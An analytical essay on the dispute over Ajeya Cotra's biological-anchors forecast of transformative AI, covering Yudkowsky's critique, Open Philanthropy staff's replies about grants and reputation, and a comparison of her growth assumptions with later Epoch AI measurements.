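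Alexander found Shulman's view persuasive and summarized it as the idea that the right method appears once enough computation is available. If that is right, the trend Cotra extrapolated already includes new methods, and they give no separate reason to expect AI earlier. Yudkowsky believed that new methods appear on their own schedule and usually reduce the computation AI needs, which would be a reason to expect it earlier. The chess record is compatible with both views.

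Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he thought methods had probably changed more often before 2012 because they were achieving less. But Yudkowsky wrote that an improvement within deep learning would also upset the calculation, if it reduced the computation needed faster than Cotra assumed. His example was a better version of mixture-of-experts, a technique in which developers train smaller networks and combine them. His case therefore depends less on whether later advances count as new methods than on how much computation they saved compared with Cotra's assumed halving time.

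### An upper bound or a best guess

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. He thought the report was useful for bounding the date of TAI rather than pinpointing it. Cotra had estimated the cost of one very expensive route to TAI, and Karnofsky saw the cheaper methods that Yudkowsky accused her of ignoring as the reason to treat her date as a soft upper bound.

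Yudkowsky had put a version of this defence into his dialogue. He answered that the compute-heavy route gives an upper bound only if it works, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He mostly suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His imaginary OpenPhil then objected that if the route might fail, AGI could need more computation than Cotra allowed, so he could not also say that her date was predictably too late.

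He granted that there was "some justice to that" and split his claim in two. He now said that the biological estimate told people very little about when AGI would come and, separately, that his own model of the world suggested Open Philanthropy's forecasts put AGI too late. In support of the second claim, he argued that modern training methods had already moved the computation required about ten orders of magnitude from the amount used by all of evolution towards the amount used by a single brain, and that more knowledge would move it further. He offered this argument only to people who insisted on anchoring to biology and did not rely on it himself. He declined to name a year, though he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

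The essay therefore makes a much better case that nobody knows when AI will arrive than that it will arrive sooner than Cotra estimated. Alexander noted that Moravec's error had been to expect AI too early, so Yudkowsky had to argue that Cotra was wrong in the opposite direction from her predecessors. But his doubts about scaling would make the median in Cotra's model later, because they would raise the 10% probability she had set aside for even the evolution anchor being too low. To get an earlier date, he needed to be fairly confident that methods that needed less compute would come soon, which depends on the growth of knowledge, and he had said nobody could graph that.

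Karnofsky's defence also has a gap. If 2050 is a soft upper bound, the best guess should be earlier, but his own median was about 2060. In the passages he quoted from her report, Cotra agreed that cheaper routes made her probabilities too low, but she thought other distortions pushed the opposite way. She treated the result as a rough central estimate and admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". She also noted that some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were still fairly confident that her probabilities were at the low end.

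He said that he and Cotra both tended to make their forecasts more conservative for "generic 'burden of proof' reasons", he more than she. He started from the ordinary view that nothing like transformative AI was close, and he wanted strong arguments before moving far from it. He thought even Moravec had done impressively well compared with that view. For someone who already expected AI soon on other grounds, he said, the report gave no positive reason to change their mind.

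This adjustment is the weakest part of Karnofsky's position, and Yudkowsky's essay contains a good argument against it. A character called Humbali, whom Yudkowsky carefully distinguishes from Open Philanthropy, says that anyone unsure of a short timeline should shift it towards 2050, because a wider distribution is humbler. Yudkowsky asks him to consider a distribution with a median 50,000 years away. It is wider still, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which is not humble. So uncertainty alone isn't a reason to choose a later date. That choice requires evidence that the original estimate is too early, which a general burden of proof doesn't provide.

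A commenter on Karnofsky's reply added that when someone has to decide what to do, the burden of proof falls on those who want to wait, because preparing early does little harm if AI turns out to be far away, while preparing late could do great harm if it is near. Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, agreed. His median estimate was almost 40 years away, but he said he often acted as though there were about 10 to 15 years left, partly because he thought work done in that case would matter most.

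### Repairing the model or discarding it

Kokotajlo read Yudkowsky's essay and agreed that the model's median was too late. He thought the long-horizon anchor was a soft upper bound on the requirement, and the medium-horizon anchor probably was too. But he did not see why anyone should start again. People need some distribution over dates to decide whether to go to graduate school or which research project to take on, and he knew of no better way to get one. He thought users could add the possibility of a new paradigm or a data shortage to the model.

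Yudkowsky thought any influence the model had on people's thinking was undue. He recommended a general policy that would work with two years' warning or less, because he didn't expect any method to give more. He also worried that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations would make readers trust the result more, however many caveats it contained.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said the same model could give either 2030 or 2050, and asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that in his case playing with the model had changed his intuitions. He accepted that people tend to fit models to their hunches, and said his own hunches still played a central part in his forecasts.

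Yudkowsky was right that the model could not settle whether to expect 2030 or 2050, because the answer depended on the inputs its users chose. Kokotajlo's approach still had an advantage, because it replaced conflicting hunches with narrower disagreements about how much compute would be required and how fast algorithms would improve. Measurements could at least partly settle the second. Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date but gave no probability distribution, so his readers had much less to check.

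### Shorter forecasts in Oxford and around the funder

Dates in the 2030s were common among people close to Open Philanthropy well before Cotra began her report. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise with well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked. Each independently drew a curve showing how likely AGI was to have arrived by each year. Ord gave the eight medians in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which was also Ord's own date.

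William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled in the same discussion what he called "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". A couple of leading AI safety researchers had begun to argue that AGI might be five years away, and DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill had the impression that people around the funder generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

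Ord's evidence is stronger than MacAskill's because Ord was reading from the curves themselves, while MacAskill was recalling events from eight years earlier and called his impression subjective. Still, MacAskill's impression fits what Cotra wrote at the time about the technical advisers. Eight colleagues at one institute are a small and unusual sample, but their medians ranged over 55 years, so they hardly shared a single view. They were also forecasting AGI rather than TAI, and someone could consistently expect AGI in 2034 and TAI in 2050. In 2025 Barnett still thought about 2050 was a reasonable median for TAI as Cotra defined it, and he stressed how demanding her definition was.

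In 2025, Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy let the longer timelines control its funding, which is a criticism of how the organisation used its forecasts. Ord's curves and MacAskill's recollection concern the forecasts themselves. They rule out one innocent explanation for the 2050 median, that nobody the staff knew and respected expected AI much sooner.

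## The case that respectability made the forecasts too late, and the staff's answer

On 20 December 2025 Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people in AI safety argue. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career, and many of Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to it. Yudkowsky wrote that people often asked him in private what he thought of the movement's record, and that he felt guilty giving answers nobody had a chance to refute. He therefore stated the belief his criticism mostly rested on and asked insiders to prove it wrong.

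### The charge

Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists generally, expected AGI too late and underestimated its danger. He said their median estimate was 30 years or more until AGI, with a chance of "utter ruin" of 10% or less. He thought they had reached these figures by bad reasoning, that the figures then controlled the funding, and that Open Philanthropy promoted them in public at the expense of better ones.

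He cited Cotra's report as his example for the date. For the danger, he cited a report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing speed Cotra had used. Carlsmith divided a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI into steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". A forecaster who divides a story into enough steps, with moderate doubt about each, can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 60% each give just under 5%, but raising each step to 80% gives 26%.

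He also recalled that when Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with Cotra, they mostly favoured later dates. Karnofsky, the most important of them, did so in 2021, when his median was about 2060.

Yudkowsky called the staff "very earnest people" whose beliefs had ended up "ultimately self-serving", but he did not accuse anyone of lying. He thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep a forecast from being influenced by what would please their funders and friends. He described the organisation as doing a "weird dance", trying to look daring while its opinions stayed too moderate. The motive he described is reputation, rather than the money that Politico's critics had suggested, and it pushes the dates later.

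Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had followed the reports when they came out, replied that he had seen them as honest attempts to work something out and share the reasoning so others could criticise it. He agreed that it was "kinda" a problem that the authors worked for a big funder, but thought it mattered more that somebody was moving the discussion forward in such detail. Both men accept that the staff were sincere, but that doesn't answer the charge, because sincere people can absorb their friends' opinions without noticing.

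### The evidence he asked for

Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people who expected shorter timelines and higher odds of ruin had directed substantial amounts of money, or that their views had determined where such amounts went. Failing that, he would accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind those views. He would not count internal discussion, forum posts by mid-level employees, or invitations for dissenters to give talks and come to parties, because he thought organisations commonly tolerate dissent that has no effect on what they do.

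Yudkowsky would count only evidence from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. When Ben West, a commenter on the EA Forum, asked about dates, Yudkowsky explained that ChatGPT had changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks. A short timeline stated in 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy had formed its views in 2020.

He also rejected the defence that Open Philanthropy had always conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He asked readers to imagine a ship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is shouting for people to get to the lifeboats, and a few passengers have begun to listen. Then a man in a much more expensive suit stands up and announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. In the story, the man's low estimate does harm because he is respectable and it makes the person shouting look hysterical.

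Yudkowsky draws a good distinction between hearing dissenters and letting them spend money. But evidence about who directed the money would mostly be in grant memos and internal emails, and nobody posted any. Those who replied relied on public documents and their own memories. Yudkowsky's terms also excluded some of the better public evidence, such as Cotra's two-year update, because it was only a forum post by an employee. She posted it, with an earlier median, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. A commenter asked whether an organisation that needed only two years to move a long way in the right direction could be hopelessly broken.

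### What the staff believed before ChatGPT

Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind research scientist who recalled the slow rounds of review, largely accepted Yudkowsky's summary. He had previously worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. He said, partly from non-public information, that if one had to attribute beliefs to the organisation as of about 2020, they would be a median of roughly 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. He added that the summary left out a great deal, and that as far as he remembered only Cotra's report gave a 30-year median. He was right about the median, since Davidson's base-rate report gave a much later date and his takeoff report an earlier one.

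Karnofsky replied by quoting odds he had published in 2021, which he said described his thinking that November and for several years before. He had also given the range of other people's estimates that he could sympathise with.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

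In his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky wrote that he now put the chance by 2036 above 50%, and indeed thought it passed 50% by about 2031. So his median had moved forward by almost 30 years in about four. His new view also falls outside the range he had been able to sympathise with in 2021, when he said he would struggle to understand anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. A forecaster can reasonably change his median when the evidence changes. It is harder to explain why he had thought his present opinion barely intelligible, and this suggests that he had been too sure of the upper limit. (By the time he replied he worked at Anthropic, so he was no more disinterested about the new date than he had been about the old one.)

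He conceded that his old odds might count as "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change had been. In his defence, he said very few people had contradicted him with comparably specific statements that now looked more correct. He said plenty of people had been confident of later dates, some of those with earlier dates had been overconfident in the other direction, and Yudkowsky's statements had been vague. He made an exception for Kokotajlo, who had argued with him in a comment thread and now seemed to him the more correct.

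This is fair as a description of what people had published. But the unpublished curves that Ord had collected in Oxford were quite specific and gave mostly much earlier dates. Karnofsky may never have seen them. They also count against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, as Ord said in the discussion.

Yudkowsky's figure for ruin was less accurate than his figure for the date. A commenter found a passage in which Karnofsky had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Karnofsky had first published the passage in August 2022, before ChatGPT, so it was admissible even though the commenter had found it quoted in a post from mid-December. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thought Karnofsky had meant "takeover" in roughly Yudkowsky's sense of ruin, and Karnofsky endorsed Habryka's account of his view for most of the period.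 The head of Open Philanthropy therefore regarded 10% as about the lowest defensible figure, whereas Yudkowsky had taken it to be the organisation's highest. Yudkowsky replied that it was still an unhelpful thing to announce on a sinking ship.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded, went further. He said many of the staff had thought the risk was above 10% and the median less than 30 years away. He had considered Carlsmith's paper silly at the time, and he believed that most Open Philanthropy staff working on grants motivated by AI risk had also put the risk higher than the paper did. He gave no names or numbers, so his account depends on his memory. It is compatible with Shah's summary, since an organisation's best-known estimates can differ from what many of its employees think.

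### Whether the median decided the grants

Shlegeris mainly argued that the median forecast had not determined the grants. Many staff believed they could do more good in scenarios where AI came early and was dangerous, so they looked for grants that would help in those scenarios. His impression was that most of the AI safety funding had aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures implied. He thought a funder acting only on the assumption that AI was over 30 years away and less than 10% likely to cause ruin would have made very different grants.

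Shlegeris cited as evidence Karnofsky's 2016 post, which had given the 10% chance by 2036 as a reason for ranking AI so highly. The post is a good choice because it predates the grants and Karnofsky was in charge of them. Shlegeris admitted that he had backed up only some of his claims and had offered no similar evidence about the risk of ruin.

A funder whose median forecast is distant could still concentrate on early dates. Suppose a grant does five times as much good if TAI arrives by 2036 as otherwise. A funder that gives arrival by 2036 a 10% chance should expect 36% of the grant's benefit to come from that scenario (0.1 × 5 = 0.5, out of a total of 1.4). The share rises to 47% at Cotra's 15%, and to 83% at 50%, which is roughly Yudkowsky's side of the dispute.

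The calculation supports Shlegeris up to a point. Early scenarios can account for a third to a half of a grant's value even when the funder thinks them unlikely. But the probability still matters. Raising it from 10% to 50% more than doubles both the early scenario's share and the expected value of the whole grant, so a funder with a shorter median would have had good reason to spend more and to spend it differently. The median would have made no difference only if early scenarios were so much more valuable that they made up most of a grant's value however unlikely they were. Shah came close to claiming that it made no difference, though only about technical research, when he wrote that the funder's beliefs had not made much difference to its grants in that area because people almost always prefer to act on the scenarios they can influence.

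Karnofsky argued generally for separating forecasts from decisions. He compared himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk, but does not need an exact probability distribution over its future price. He said he usually tried to do the least forecasting that would still lead to good decisions. He had thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty of reason for urgency, and a bold bet compared with what most people assumed.

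He also said that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He produced no documents from those exercises, but a comment he made during that period gives his account some support. In the discussion of his 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, he said that he often acted as though 10 to 15 years were left. He wrote this a year before ChatGPT, when nobody was accusing him of letting the median forecast decide what Open Philanthropy did.

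Karnofsky thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse. Many of them had wanted more money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and less for policy. He had also met the attitude that the goal was to give out as much money as possible. He did not wish there had been more of that attitude, even assuming AGI was now one year away. He accepted that Open Philanthropy might have made bad decisions, and asked critics to say which ones and why.

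That is a reasonable request, and Yudkowsky's post did not name a grant that the wrong median had caused or prevented. But Karnofsky was judging his own record, and he did not name a grant that a short timeline had caused either. His argument shows that a bad median need not lead to bad grants. To find out whether it did here, someone would have to compare the grants the funder made with the ones it turned down.

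Yudkowsky replied that the trouble went beyond the funder's own choices. He thought that when an organisation tells applicants it mostly expects AI to be far off and survivable but will fund some papers just in case, the resulting papers tend to do more harm than good. He attributed this to both selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but said he didn't know how much each contributed. He cited Open Philanthropy's prize contest and its use of superforecasters as further signs of the same problem. One commenter said this poorly described the staff's attitudes and thought Yudkowsky's disparaging language was making his account less accurate.

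Yudkowsky also remembered a warning about his institute's funding, and an employee had declined to share an opinion with Shah, who found the refusal frustrating. Shah argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to copy anyone, but acknowledged that researchers might have conformed anyway. He said that some communities certainly deferred to Open Philanthropy, though he guessed they did so out of respect for its thinking rather than for its money.

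Neither man gave a date or a name for these conversations, and no document backs up either of them. Apart from Karnofsky, the two men who defended the grants in most detail came from organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded. They were well placed to know, but if Yudkowsky is right about grantees, one would also expect them to defend Open Philanthropy.

### Whether Open Philanthropy promoted the long dates

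Shah did not think Open Philanthropy had set out to promote a 30-year median. He remembered nothing he would call mainly promotional, and said the organisation had published the reports to improve the discussion. Yudkowsky maintained that Open Philanthropy had been guided by Cotra's estimate and had promoted it. He said he would probably not have objected if the staff had labelled the report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. He blamed Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored and cited the work, more than he blamed Cotra.

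Both sides can cite the public record. Cotra had asked people not to spread her draft in simplified form, but the following year Karnofsky praised her forecast on his blog. Because he headed the organisation, his praise was a kind of promotion, even if he added caveats and was only explaining his own views.

Shlegeris thought Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind planning for AI to arrive in less than 30 years. Karnofsky's 2016 posts are an example. This may not be the support for a dissenting view that Yudkowsky asked for. He wanted to see support for people whose median was shorter, while Shlegeris was describing support for taking seriously the early part of a distribution whose median was long. Shlegeris's facts are therefore compatible with the claim that Open Philanthropy never backed a short median before ChatGPT.

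One recollection suggests that the public dates may have been later than some private ones. A LessWrong comment that appears in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes a private talk in 2018. It was hosted by about two people who, the commenter said, worked closely with Open Philanthropy or were regarded by it as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was worth getting into without also concluding that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy was a significant part of how Open Philanthropy came to believe and say what it did. Another reader wished that people would publish a hash of beliefs they had to keep secret. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets an author prove later that the text existed without revealing it now.

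Nobody can check this story as told. The commenter named no speakers, gave no details and relied on a seven-year-old memory. If it is accurate, it weakens Karnofsky's point that few people had published specific short timelines, because some of the best-informed people may have kept quiet on purpose. But in the story they kept quiet for fear of starting a race, not to look respectable. The story is also about advisers, and it does not show that Cotra changed a number to match what they were willing to say in public. She had disclosed that some of the technical advisers thought her probabilities were at the low end.

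### Relations with Yudkowsky's institute

Other people in the discussion suggested that Open Philanthropy had kept its distance from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, to protect its own reputation. One commenter had heard a rumour that this began when Open Philanthropy staff interviewed academics about making grants in AI. According to the rumour, the academics all dismissed MIRI as cranks, and the staff concluded that associating with it would damage their credibility.

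The commenter thought that Open Philanthropy's report on a grant to MIRI supported the rumour. By the commenter's account, the funder could have picked any amount between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. Even if this is right, it doesn't show what the funder wanted to signal. It may have doubted MIRI's research and not wanted a large grant to look like an endorsement. It may also have worried about what academics would think of its association with MIRI, and only this would be a case of respectability overriding judgement.

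Some evidence supports the second explanation. Karnofsky published a list of objections to the institute in 2012, when it was called the Singularity Institute and he helped run GiveWell, so his doubts predated Open Philanthropy's work on AI by several years. By September 2016 he had become much more worried about AI, and *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI first. But he could have come to share the institute's concern and still thought little of its research.

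Open Philanthropy also became more generous to MIRI later. In 2020, well before ChatGPT, it recommended a grant of about $7.7 million over two years to the institute, whose founder thought that AI would probably destroy humanity. The grant is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funder would not let itself be seen with MIRI, though it may have reflected other people's recommendations and does not show that anyone at Open Philanthropy agreed with MIRI's founder.

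There was also contact over research. Shah believed that Nate Soares of MIRI had been an expert reviewer of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Yudkowsky would presumably call this tolerated dissent, since Carlsmith still published his 5% estimate.

Shlegeris said that getting people to take MIRI seriously had never been a core aim of Open Philanthropy. Another commenter, who was disappointed in Open Philanthropy but doubted much of Yudkowsky's account, remembered hearing its staff be dismissive about MIRI once or twice, and added that many of MIRI's research directions had not aged well either. The commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy might have done some of its work to persuade outside sceptics that its programme was legitimate. This could bias an organisation's thinking, but it might also have attracted other billionaires, and MIRI's reliance on a small circle had its own dangers.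 On this reading, respectability was a deliberate strategy, which would explain a preference for long, heavily reviewed reports more easily than it would explain the forecast of 2050.

Reputation may have limited the funding more directly in later years. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project's reputational risk had to be *obviously* low, because the staff did not have enough contact with Moskovitz's foundation to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was fairly one-sided. If Habryka is right, concern for appearances could steer this funder's money, but he dates the change to after all the forecasts had come out. His account is therefore weak evidence about 2020,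 and may even suggest that the staff were freer then.

### When the takeoff report was ready

Davidson's takeoff report, with a median of 2043, was the clearest case of Open Philanthropy publishing a shorter timeline. But *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on Astral Codex Ten, dates the report to January 2023, which was too late to count under Yudkowsky's rule.

Shah argued that the work behind Davidson's report should count anyway. He thought the basic argument and conclusions had probably existed well before ChatGPT, since these investigations were slow and Davidson had published his previous reports in March and June 2021. He also raised and responded to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until ChatGPT made short timelines acceptable.

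Shah answered that a large, dysfunctional organisation could not have moved so fast. In two months, its staff would have had to notice that people no longer made faces at short timelines, and its executives would have had to change the strategy and tell everyone else. Someone further down would have had to remember the suppressed report, bring it up to its published standard, and get it past a communications team still working by the old rules. Shah also said he disbelieved the suspicion because of what he had seen of the team, though he granted that the decision might not have been theirs.

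The contributor's testimony is the best in the discussion because the contributor worked on the model's engineering and dates the spreadsheet version to December 2021. But it fits less well with Shah's argument about speed. Shah thought polishing the report was one of the steps that would take a slow organisation too long. If the report was "basically final" well before ChatGPT, as the contributor said, nobody had to polish it after ChatGPT came out, and a quick release then is easier to imagine.

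The length of the work is a better reason to doubt that anyone held the report back. About 13 months passed between the spreadsheet and publication, which is normal by Shah's account of how long these investigations lasted. A year of revisions beginning in December 2021 would have run until about the end of 2022, leaving little time for a finished report to go unpublished. The phrase "well before" could mean a gap of a few months, but the review process could easily have taken that long. One reviewer's undated form, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, shows that the reviewer had read parts of the report in depth, studied a separate description of the mathematics and tried the interactive version. Davidson was still calling the work a draft in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post that introduced it to the public.

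So no suspicious delay needs explaining, and nobody in the discussion claimed to have seen anyone block the report. But the forecast itself may have changed during 2022. The contributor said that the model and the argument existed in December 2021, but didn't give the median the model produced then. A saved copy of the spreadsheet would show whether Open Philanthropy's staff had access to a date in the early 2040s a year before ChatGPT. If they did, the organisation had been paying an employee to develop a shorter forecast as his main work, which goes further than tolerating a dissenter socially but not as far as letting him direct the grants.

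## Did the 2050s median come from the evidence or from social pressure?

By 2025 researchers had enough data on AI development to check several of Cotra's inputs. Errors in the numbers she was free to choose would suggest she was aiming for a respectable date, while errors in the numbers she took from published research would suggest that the evidence available in 2020 was poor. Most of the error in her growth rates comes from the published research, but two of her own judgement calls made it worse.

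### Her inputs and what happened

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's takeoff model with newer measurements from Epoch AI and published the results in *Takeoff speeds update*. Davidson based so much of his model on Cotra's that most of the corrections also apply to hers. Alexander relied on them in February 2026, when he revisited Cotra's report for Astral Codex Ten. The table compares Cotra's central values with the measurements, expressed as multiples per year, so 1.4 means annual growth of 40%.

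| Input | Cotra's central values from 2025 | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of the run | left out | counted in the next row |
| FLOP in the largest run | 1.9 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 11 to 12 |

Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox puts Davidson's figure at about 2.5-fold. Both can be right, because Cotra's central values average about 3.6-fold a year over the 2020s and about 2.5-fold after that. The rate for the 2020s is higher because she assumed budgets would jump to $1 billion by 2025. For actual growth, Alexander uses 10.7-fold a year and Crox about 12-fold.

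Alexander thought Cotra had forecast spending and prices very well. In the discussion under his review, he said she had predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. She did badly on algorithmic progress, which she forecast at 30% a year and he puts at 200%.

A simple sum shows how much this matters. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's median requirement with 2020 methods was about 3 × 10^34, or 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, so the crossing takes 21 years and ends in about 2041. At 10.7-fold a year it takes 11 years and ends in about 2031. (Alexander's earlier review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives her median as 10^35 FLOP, which adds a year at most.) Changing one rate at a time shows where the ten years come from:

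| Growth in FLOP | Growth in algorithms | Combined | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8, as expected | 1.3, as expected | 3.6 | 21 |
| 3.6, as measured | 1.3, as expected | 4.7 | 17 |
| 2.8, as expected | 3.0, as measured | 8.3 | 12 |
| 3.6, as measured | 3.0, as measured | 10.7 | 11 |

Correcting the algorithms alone saves more than eight years. Correcting only the hardware saves less than four.

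### Why the full model gave a later date

Cotra's median was 2052, about a decade later than the 21-year sum gives, because growth in her model slows. With her central values, effective compute grows about fivefold a year until 2025, then 2.5-fold, and less than twofold once spending reaches its limit. This slowdown delays the crossing to about 2047, and the full model's other limits account for the rest of the delay.

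So a low estimate of algorithmic progress delays the crossing by more than the simple sum suggests, because each year of delay pushes it further into the period of slow growth. The measured rates can't continue for long either. Crox thought training runs could keep growing at their current pace only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and roughly as much again on serving customers. But at 10.7-fold a year, the crossing is almost complete by then.

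Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but he leaves out Crox's other change, which was to cut the computation required for AGI from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox started from the public version of the model, which gave 2040 as the date for full automation of the economy. (The median of Davidson's many runs was 2043.) Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, the lower computation requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth ahead and ran three scenarios, which gave dates of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of 2030.

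The lower requirement is much harder to defend than the growth rates. Crox assumed that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated that training them took roughly 10^27 effective FLOP, then added most of the six orders of magnitude that Davidson had put between 1% and 100% automation. He had some support for the starting point, because METR had found that the best models of the time scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts who worked for four hours. But he admitted that the percentage was hard to ground in data, and the size of the gap is still Davidson's guess.

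Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones also has a problem, because she capped the total gain from better algorithms at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Eleven years of threefold annual progress would exceed even the highest cap. If the cap for the medium-horizon anchor were three orders of magnitude, the middle of her range, a developer would still need 3 × 10^31 actual FLOP. On her trends for prices and budgets, that becomes affordable in about 2044, only three years earlier than before, however fast the algorithms improve. A cap of five orders of magnitude would bring the date to about 2036. Getting a date near 2030 from her model requires lifting the cap, which she chose herself, as well as correcting the rate.

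### Where the slow rate came from

Cotra's main source on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 AlexNet study, whose trend rested on only six image classifiers. In the passage that Alexander reprints, she also cites their finding that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its solving time every 13 months from 1996 to 2017 on fixed hardware. She had not examined Katja Grace's older survey of six fields in detail and relied on Christiano's reading of it. Cotra had not searched systematically for other work and said she might be missing some.

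The AlexNet result converts to 1.7-fold progress a year, the optimisation software to 1.9-fold, and Christiano's reading of the survey to anywhere from 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold. At Epoch's rate of threefold a year, the requirement halves every seven or eight months, which is faster than anything in Cotra's sources. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment towards slower progress accounts for about three-tenths of the gap between her rate and Epoch's, and the difference between the AlexNet figure and Epoch's rate accounts for the rest.

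Alexander attributes the AlexNet figure to the choice of task. He writes that later research found the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, but had far more left to find at the frontier. Cotra, by contrast, had reasoned that people make faster progress on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark. Both arguments were plausible in 2020, and she had no data on frontier models to choose between them. She wrote that there was massive room for judgement about the adjustment, and that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust towards faster progress.

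The threefold figure is also less solid than it looks in a table. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the yearly threefold fall in development costs to new training techniques and better data. But Crox points out that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than a count of FLOP, and the known problems don't all point the same way:

- Some improvements, such as careful tuning of a model's settings, work for one family of models and do not carry over to the next. Counting them makes progress look too fast.
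- The transformer, the design behind modern language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse than them at small scale. Measurements on small models therefore miss part of the gain.
- Critics of Epoch's method say it confuses cheaper ways of running existing models with progress towards better ones.
- Training for step-by-step reasoning, as in o1, may have raised the rate well above threefold.

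To allow for the critics, Crox ran his most conservative scenario with algorithms improving only 1.5-fold a year. In the simple sum, that rate and the measured growth in FLOP give a crossing of 16 years, ending in about 2036. So the sum gives an earlier date than it did with Cotra's inputs, even if progress has been half as fast as Epoch believes. Epoch was an Open Philanthropy grantee, so the funder had paid some of the people whose data made its forecasts look slow.

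### Who noticed, and what else they blamed

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model rested on the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. He added, almost as an aside, that readers should trust her numbers even less because the forecast for algorithms was based on so little research. Alexander thought he was wrong about Moore's law, which turned out not to matter much, but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

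Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer. He guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the price trend and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. This is probably the most useful of the criticisms. An author with only one relevant study would naturally give a wide range. If Cotra had given some weight to halving times of eight months and some to four years, her median might have stayed where it was, but the chance of TAI by the early 2030s would have risen. Her model gave TAI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review.

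In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shah agreed that the timelines in Cotra's report were too long, but he attributed this mainly to her leaving out the help AI would give to research before TAI arrived. He credited Open Philanthropy with pointing this out itself, in Davidson's takeoff report.

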